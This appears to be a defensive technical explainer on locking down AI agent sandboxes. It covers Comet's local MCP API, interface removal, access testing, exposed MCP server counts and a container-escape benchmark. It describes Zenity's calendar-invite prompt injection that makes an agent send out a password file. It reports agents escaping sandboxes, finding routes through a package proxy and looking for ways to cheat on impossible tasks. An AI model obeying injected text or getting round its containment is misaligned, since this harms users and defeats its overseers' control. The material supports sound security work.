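The API made a malicious extension more dangerous, even though Perplexity was right that the demonstration needed a user's help and SquareX never showed that the easier routes worked. Extensions in other browsers cannot normally start arbitrary programs. They use native messaging, which lets an extension contact only local programs that someone has registered in advance. SquareX's Kabilan Sakthivel pointed to this safeguard in SiliconANGLE (2025). Litty, an expert quoted in Security Buzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security*, considered built-in extensions normal but thought users should not be able to replace them, even in developer mode.

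The companies also disagree about the original report. SquareX says it notified Perplexity on 4 November and heard nothing. Perplexity says it received a link to a document it could not open, asked for access and got no reply.

Comet's API did badly on the removal tests, even if the attack was impractical. It could start any program, although a given tool needs only one, and native messaging was a narrower substitute. It also connected a browser that opens untrusted pages to a service with the user's full permissions, with access restricted by website address. The API may also have had no current use. Dwyer spoke of users setting up local tool servers, but TestingCatalog's *Perplexity tests Messages integration and usage credits* (2026) described that option in Comet as still unreleased in February 2026.

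### Local access after the API

Perplexity disabled the API in an unannounced update within about a day of SquareX's announcement. SquareX's demonstration then failed with the message "Local MCP is not enabled", which suggests that Perplexity switched the API off without deleting it. Perplexity told Help Net Security that it acted out of caution, because the publicity would encourage people to try their own attacks. Sharma hoped the company would not restore the API without telling users.

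Comet's agent could still read local files by opening them in the browser, as a person would. Zenity Labs, the research group of a security company, showed in *PerplexedBrowser* that a prompt injection in a calendar invitation could make the agent read a file of passwords and send its contents to an attacker's website. The user only had to ask Comet to accept the meeting.

Zenity reported this on 22 October 2025. Perplexity's first fix, in January 2026, blocked the agent from opening file addresses, but Zenity got past it by writing the address in a different form. Since a second fix in February, the agent cannot open local files through the browser, whatever its instructions, but the user still can. Removing access only for the agent was harder than disabling the whole API, because Perplexity had to find every route the agent could take while keeping the feature for users.

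Perplexity then built local access into other products. In February 2026, it launched Computer, a cloud-based agent that Fortune (2026) contrasted with agents that have deep access to a personal machine. By May, a new Mac app gave Computer access to local files and applications. The feature, called Personal Computer, can also control Comet, according to MacTech's *Personal Computer now available to all users on macOS* (2026). In October, Perplexity announced a mode that runs the model and agent entirely on the Mac and sends data to the cloud only with the user's approval, as Voorhees (2026) reported in *Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents*.

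A separate app is an improvement for people who want only a browser, because they do not have to install the part that reaches their files. For people who use both, one agent can again read web pages and work with local files. Perplexity says the agent asks for approval before sensitive actions. MacRumors' *Perplexity's New Mac App Brings Personal Computer to Pro Users* (2026) reports that it creates files in a sandbox and that its actions are reversible, but nobody can reverse the disclosure of a password file.

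### Degrees of removal

An operator can remove an interface in several ways, which differ in who can still use it or bring it back. From weakest to strongest, these are hiding it from the model, disabling it with a setting, starting it only on demand, leaving it off, and building the sandbox without it.

Hiding a tool from the model leaves the service behind it running, so a stranger, a script on a web page or another program may still be able to contact it.

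A setting can stop every caller if the service enforces it, but its protection depends on the default and on who can change it. Anthropic's *Enterprise configuration* lists switches for local tool servers and desktop extensions in the Claude desktop app, both on by default. In company installations of Comet, administrators can set policies that users cannot override, according to Perplexity's *Installing Comet for Enterprise Windows*. A program with administrator rights could probably change these policies.

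A switch may also fail to work as labelled. In a lawsuit filed on 27 November 2026, two Comet users allege that the browser's built-in extensions kept sending Perplexity the full addresses of pages they visited after they had turned off access to their browsing history. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* reports that the court had not ruled and Perplexity had not filed a response.

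An interface that starts on demand is open only while someone needs it. A supervisor asks for the interface, the relay starts the service, and a timer later stops the service and closes any open connections. While the service is running, it needs the same authentication and limits as a permanent one.

A program that never starts opens no port to attack, but turning off a feature does not always stop its program from starting. In *Is it possible to stop the IDE from loading and using chrome-devtools-mcp?*, a user of Google's Antigravity editor reported that the editor kept launching the Chrome debugging tool server in the background after they had tried to disable it. They noticed the server in the list of running programs. This is one person's report, and Chrome should still ask the user before the server connects to the browser.

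A sandbox built without the program gives the strongest protection. Perplexity's older Mac app came close to this, because Apple's sandbox for App Store apps prevented it from running local tool servers. Users who wanted those servers had to install a separate helper program, as 9to5Mac explained. Without the helper, the app had no local tool interface that an attacker could switch on.

| Degree of removal | Outsider on the network | Web page the agent opens | Another process on the machine | The agent itself |
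|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the model | No protection | No protection from scripts; injected text cannot call the tool through the harness | No protection | Stops calls through the harness, but not through a shell |
| Disabled by a setting | Stops callers if the service enforces the setting | Same | Stops processes that cannot change the setting | Stops the agent if it cannot change the setting |
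| Started on demand, with an expiry | Stops callers outside the permitted period | Same | Same, if the process cannot start the service | Same, if the agent cannot start the service |
| Not started | Stops callers | Stops the page unless another service can start the program | Stops processes that cannot start the program | Stops the agent if it cannot start the program |
| Absent from the build | Stops callers | Stops the page | The process would have to bring its own copy | The agent would have to install or write a copy |

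Removing a privileged service helps even when the agent can install its own copy of the software, because the copy usually has only the permissions of the agent's own account. If the research agent installed a second browser, for instance, that browser would not have the logins stored in the first.

### What removal costs

Debugging is slower without access to the browser's internals. WebKit's *Introducing the Safari MCP server for web developers* describes a developer who finds a fault in a page, takes a screenshot, explains the problem to an agent, and repeats this until the fix works. With a debugging interface, the agent can do more of the investigation itself. An operator can keep that interface in a development sandbox with test accounts and leave it out of the sandbox that handles real accounts. Some faults may appear only with real accounts, so developers may occasionally need to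 enable the interface there temporarily.

Removing the live view makes an agent harder to supervise. A log helps people reconstruct what happened, but it does not let them take over. AI Agent Index's *Comet*, an entry in a catalogue of agent products hosted by MIT, found no published approach to sandboxing for Comet, but it did find a visible record of the agent's actions and a way to pause or stop it at any time. Users have more reason to want those controls when there is no sandbox. But the controls are not enough on their own. In one of Zenity's tests, Comet warned the user only after it had sent a file's contents, and in another it gave no warning.

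Developers who lose an interface may build a less secure replacement. Perplexity's helper program, which the company offered openly, was one such workaround. It ran outside Apple's restrictions, and users had to enter the command for each server, often copying it from an open-source project. Perplexity warned them to check the software's security themselves. An operator who removes an interface should therefore find out who was using it and offer them a supported alternative.

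A switch that disables several interfaces at once makes workarounds more likely. Anthropic's instructions for turning off Claude's Chrome extension list the switch for local tool servers as an alternative method. An administrator who uses that switch to stop browser control may also disable a database tool that employees need, and then face pressure to turn everything back on.

Agents may also look for another route when an interface is removed. OpenAI's agents found new ways through the package proxy after the company's changes of 6 July, and agents with impossible tasks were especially likely to start looking for ways to cheat. An operator should remove or change any task that depends on a missing tool. The operator can also set the harness to show the agent a message that the tool is unavailable and to accept "I could not complete this" as a valid result. This may give the agent less reason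 to search for another route, but the operator still has to block the routes it might find.

### Removing interfaces from the research agent's container

For the comparison of unemployment figures, the research company could decide as follows:

| Interface | Decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's debugging port | Never start it, and use the pipe | The company has to maintain the browser helper |
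| Raw CDP for developers | Start it on demand in a copy of the container without logins | Some faults may not appear in the copy |
| Shell | Keep it, under its restricted account | The agent can run any script that the account permits |
| View-only screen | Keep it | Employees have to log in to watch |
| Mouse and keyboard control | Start it on demand for ten minutes | A supervisor has to request it before intervening |
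| Package proxy | Block the container's access and install the packages in advance | Staff have to rebuild the container's image to add a package |
| Login to the publishing site | Remove it, and have the supervisor copy the draft across | A few minutes of work for each draft |

The shell gives the agent more power than it needs to compare two sets of figures. If every task were that simple, a tool with a few fixed calculations could replace the shell. The company keeps it because the agent also writes analyses that nobody can specify in advance, and because the account and firewall limit what a script can affect.

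Removing the publishing login would prevent unwanted changes more reliably than the web filter, because a browser without the login cannot publish or delete articles, whereas the filter has to recognise every request that could. Whether to remove the login depends on the workload. A supervisor can easily copy one draft a week, but a company that produces dozens a day may prefer to keep the login and maintain the filter.

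Access to the package proxy is easier to give up if the agent uses the same few analysis packages each time. The firewall can block the container from contacting the proxy while other machines continue to use it. If a later task needs a package that isn't installed, the agent's script will fail. The harness should let the agent report the missing package and stop, so an employee can decide whether to add it to the image.

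## How can an operator check that the limits hold?

An operator can try to use every interface from each place a caller might be, and confirm that only the intended callers succeed. Checking the configuration files is not enough, because they record what someone meant to allow, which may differ from what the system allows. InfoQ (2026) reported on an Anthropic audit that found three incidents, across six test runs, in which Claude models reached the public internet. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but mistakes in the containers' network settings had left a route to the internet. Trying to open an outside website from each container would probably have revealed that route before the tests began.

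### Listing the interfaces

Staff can compare two lists. The first uses the design, the start-up scripts and the product documentation to list each interface and its intended caller. The second lists the open ports, Unix sockets and outbound connections of both the container and the host, as found on the running system. Anything that appears on only one list needs an explanation.

A list of ports is not detailed enough, because one port can serve many web addresses with different checks. For example, OpenClaw's unprotected helper route was on the same port as its control bridge.

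ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* describes a free tool that does part of this check. It runs inside a sandbox and reports what it can reach, including Unix sockets, which it finds by searching the file system. A faster mode skips some large folders and can miss sockets there. The tool does not prevent an agent from rewriting its report, so staff should run it themselves under the shell's account.

### Testing from five positions

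For the internet test, staff try every port on the host's public addresses from a machine outside the company's network, since the firewall may trust an office computer. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes scanners that are already searching the internet for open MCP servers.

To test access from a neighbouring container, staff start an ordinary container on the same Docker network and try to reach the research container and the host from it. This test would have found OpenClaw's open CDP relay, which an internet scan of a default installation would have missed.

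When testing from another process on the host, the operator should use an ordinary account. An administrator can open almost anything there, so a test with administrator rights would reveal little about whether the limits hold.

Staff can test from the agent's browser by loading a harmless page whose script tries to contact the loopback address, the host and the package proxy. They should check the logs of those services as well as the page, because a browser can deliver a request and then prevent the script from reading the reply. The company's web filter would block the test page, so staff need a copy of the container with a temporary exception for that page.

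Staff use the agent's shell and restricted account to try each socket, the relay, the package proxy, an outside website and a direct DNS lookup.

Each test that expects a refusal needs a matching test that expects success, because unwanted callers also fail when the relay has crashed, which would look like a pass. Staff therefore also confirm that the harness can open a page and that a supervisor can watch it. They then repeat these legitimate calls with one thing wrong, such as an expired token, a token from another session, or mouse input from an employee who is only allowed to watch.

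The table gives the expected results for the research agent after the company has removed the interfaces the agent does not need. "Cannot connect" means that the caller never reaches the service. "Refused" means that the service receives the request and rejects it, so the service's own check is the only remaining protection.

| Interface | Internet | Neighbouring container | Another process on the host | Page in the agent's browser | Agent's own shell |
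|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay for commands | Cannot connect | Cannot connect | Refused without certificate and token | Web filter blocks it | Firewall blocks it |
| Chrome's debugging port | No port | No port | No port | No port | No port |
| Browser helper's socket | Cannot connect | Cannot connect | Permission denied | Cannot open sockets | Permission denied |
| Shell | Cannot connect | Cannot connect | Cannot open the relay's pipe | Cannot connect | Runs commands under its restricted account |
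| View-only screen | Cannot connect | Cannot connect | Refused without an employee login | Web filter blocks it | Firewall blocks it |
| Mouse and keyboard control | Cannot connect | Cannot connect | Refused without a supervisor's approved session | Web filter blocks it | Firewall blocks it |
| Web filter | Cannot connect | Refused | Refused | Opens only the two statistics sites | Firewall blocks it |
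| Package proxy | Cannot connect | Works only if that container installs packages | Works only if the host installs packages | Web filter blocks it | Firewall blocks it |

Staff should test mouse and keyboard control again after its ten-minute limit has passed, using a connection opened before then, because the timer might block new connections but leave existing ones working.

### Why one test is not enough

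An update can open an interface that was closed or add a new one, as OpenClaw's password fix did. The company therefore needs to repeat the tests after any change to the harness, the container image, the firewall or a tool server.

Unsafe settings are common enough in tool servers to justify checking for them. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) scanned 14,353 MCP servers and found that nearly one in ten listened on all addresses, had authentication turned off or let any website read their replies. Correcting for false alarms lowered the figure to 6.83%. These are software settings, and some of the servers have no internet address.

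Operators also need to run new tests when they change the model, even if nothing else changes. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and that each new model has new abilities that it may use in unexpected ways. Staff can test only the routes around the limits that they think of, so operators can also use agents to look for others, as OpenAI has done to test its defences.

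### How many tool servers are open to the internet?

Internet scans suggest that many operators would fail the first of the five tests. In July 2025, the security company Knostic found 1,862 exposed MCP servers. Three larger or more detailed studies followed in 2026: *MCP Servers on the Internet* by Censys, a company that scans the whole internet; *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues; and *Exposed by Design* by the independent researcher Padilla.

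| Study | How it counted | Result | What could distort the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knostic, July 2025 | Searched Shodan, an index of internet-connected machines | 1,862 servers; all 119 in a sample listed their tools without a login | Shodan may not have indexed every server |
| Censys, April 2026 | Exchanged MCP's opening messages and recorded the tools on offer, without running them | 12,520 services on 28 April; over 21,000 by 6 May | The scan was only four days old at the first count, and some servers were probably decoys |
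| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | Took 28,715 candidates from Shodan and a similar index, then contacted each one | 7,973 live servers, of which 3,233 (41%) had no authentication | Omits servers missing from both indexes |
| Padilla, July 2026 | Combined eleven sources and confirmed each server | 640 servers over four runs | Checked at most 4,110 candidate addresses in a run |

The count by Zhou and colleagues gives the best evidence on authentication, because two researchers checked 100 of the servers by hand and found only one that was not an MCP server. Most of the open servers they examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one let anyone who connected to it access more than 5,000 customer records.

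Censys's count nearly doubled over eight days while its scanner was still finding existing servers, so the number of servers did not necessarily double. Censys classed 687 of the services it found as offering control of a system, such as running commands, and another 18 as browser automation.

Padilla reports that 91.8% of the 414 servers tested in depth did not use OAuth. Some of these servers may require a fixed key instead, as 29% of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' study did, so the share with no authentication could be lower. Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers in one run had disappeared three days later, so any count soon goes out of date.

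A server that lists its tools to anonymous callers may still refuse to run them. The cloud security company Wiz found in *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* that about 70% of exposed servers listed all their tools to an anonymous caller, and about 42% returned real data when the caller used one. An operator's test should therefore include a harmless tool call as well as a connection.

None of these studies counted Chrome debugging ports; the 18 browser services in Censys's count are MCP servers. Counting by port number would be unreliable, because a relay can use any port and port 9222 may belong to Chrome's approval mode. A reliable count would have to check how each port responds to a version request.

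### Can a model break out of the container?

The five tests check who can use each interface, but not whether an agent can break the container's isolation. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models can break isolation that has a known weakness.

In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) gave each model a shell in a container inside a virtual machine. The model's goal was to read a secret text stored in the virtual machine but outside the container. A model that succeeded was still inside the virtual machine, which had no known vulnerabilities.

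The benchmark has 18 tasks, each with a deliberate weakness in one of three parts of the system: the orchestration software that manages groups of containers, the runtime that starts and configures them, or the kernel they share with the host. Each model made five attempts at each task. The paper came out in March 2026 with results for nine models, and the researchers added later models within about two months. The averages below come from their results for each task. The token limit caps how much text a model can process in one attempt.

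| Model | Token limit | Orchestration (4 tasks) | Runtime (8 tasks) | Kernel (6 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 2.5 million | 5% | 8% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 5% | 25% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5 million | 0% | 33% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 25% | 35% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.5 million | 20% | 38% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5 million | 25% | 65% | 17% |
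| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 25% | 73% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 25% | 75% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 30% | 78% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 30% | 90% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 25% | 93% | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 65% | 93% | 87% |

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded in 84% of its attempts and completed every task at least once. It crashed the sandbox in all 14 of its failed attempts. Some of the improvement over the March results comes from a token limit 40 times higher. But the public tasks now leave little room to measure stronger models, and current models may be able to do more than even the later scores show.

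Low scores do not always mean low ability. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped trying before it ran out of tokens, often after asking for proof that it had permission.

One runtime task tested whether models could escape a container by using its access to Docker's own control interface. Twelve of the 13 models escaped in every attempt, and GPT-5-nano escaped in three out of five. Even a weak model will probably be able to use such an interface if an operator leaves it within the agent's reach.

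The researchers also made mistakes in their own set-up. During development, models found four unintended escape routes. Two relied on default login details in the virtual machine, and two on kernel flaws other than the one in the task. The researchers replaced the login details and closed the other routes, which they found by reading records of the models' actions.

The scores show that a configuration mistake or a missed update can be enough to let an agent escape. They do not measure how likely an agent is to escape from a well-maintained sandbox, because every task contained a weakness, the prompt told the model to escape, and nobody was monitoring it. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it. The research company could follow this advice by running its container in a dedicated virtual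 machine. AISI says it is essential to keep testing models' ability to escape, and has published the benchmark so that others can do so.

### Scoring a sandbox in seven layers

georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a developer's blog post, introduced an open system for comparing sandboxes in March 2026. It scores seven layers of defence separately: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging. The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, rates the strength of each layer from 0 to 4. Its examples for the network layer show how the scale works:

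| Strength | Meaning | Example for the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | Unrestricted access |
| 1 | The agent can ignore or bypass the limit | A proxy setting that programs may disregard |
| 2 | A separate program enforces the limit, and the operator can change it | A proxy that receives all traffic and inspects it |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the session | A kernel filter that checks addresses |
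| 4 | The thing to protect does not exist inside the sandbox | No network connection |

A second score, from 0 to 3, rates how precise the control is. The inspecting proxy scores higher than the kernel filter because it can distinguish between kinds of requests to the same website.

georgebuilds scored 26 products and found none that covered all seven layers well. The hosting company E2B scored 4 for isolation, since each sandbox is a small virtual machine, but only 1 for credentials, because the agent could read secrets in environment variables. E2B now documents a credential broker, so the credentials score may be out of date. The suggested remedy is to combine products, relying on the higher-scoring one in each layer. This works only if the agent cannot bypass one product by going through the other.

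A score describes the type of defence, not whether it works in a particular installation. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder tried to score the sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped in July. The network layer appeared to earn a 2, the taxonomy's threshold for helping to prevent data theft, yet the agents got out through a flaw in the package proxy. OpenAI had disclosed too little to score most of the other layers.

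TechRadar also points out that nearly all the published product scores come from documentation, not tests. The taxonomy has no score for what happens after a sandbox fails, such as whether the operator can stop the agent and replace stolen credentials. Its logging score also doesn't cover how quickly a warning reaches a person.

The project supplies a program, ast-probe, that tests a sandbox from inside and could run automatically after each update. However, it cannot detect logs kept outside the sandbox, it misclassifies some virtual machines as unprotected computers, and it may count ordinary file permissions as control over the agent's actions.

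The seven layers cover what the agent can do but not who can send commands to the sandbox, which is the most important gap for control interfaces. A product could score 4 in every layer and still have a control bridge that accepts commands from any program on the host, as OpenClaw's did. Ast-probe might not detect such a bridge, because it tests only from the agent's position.
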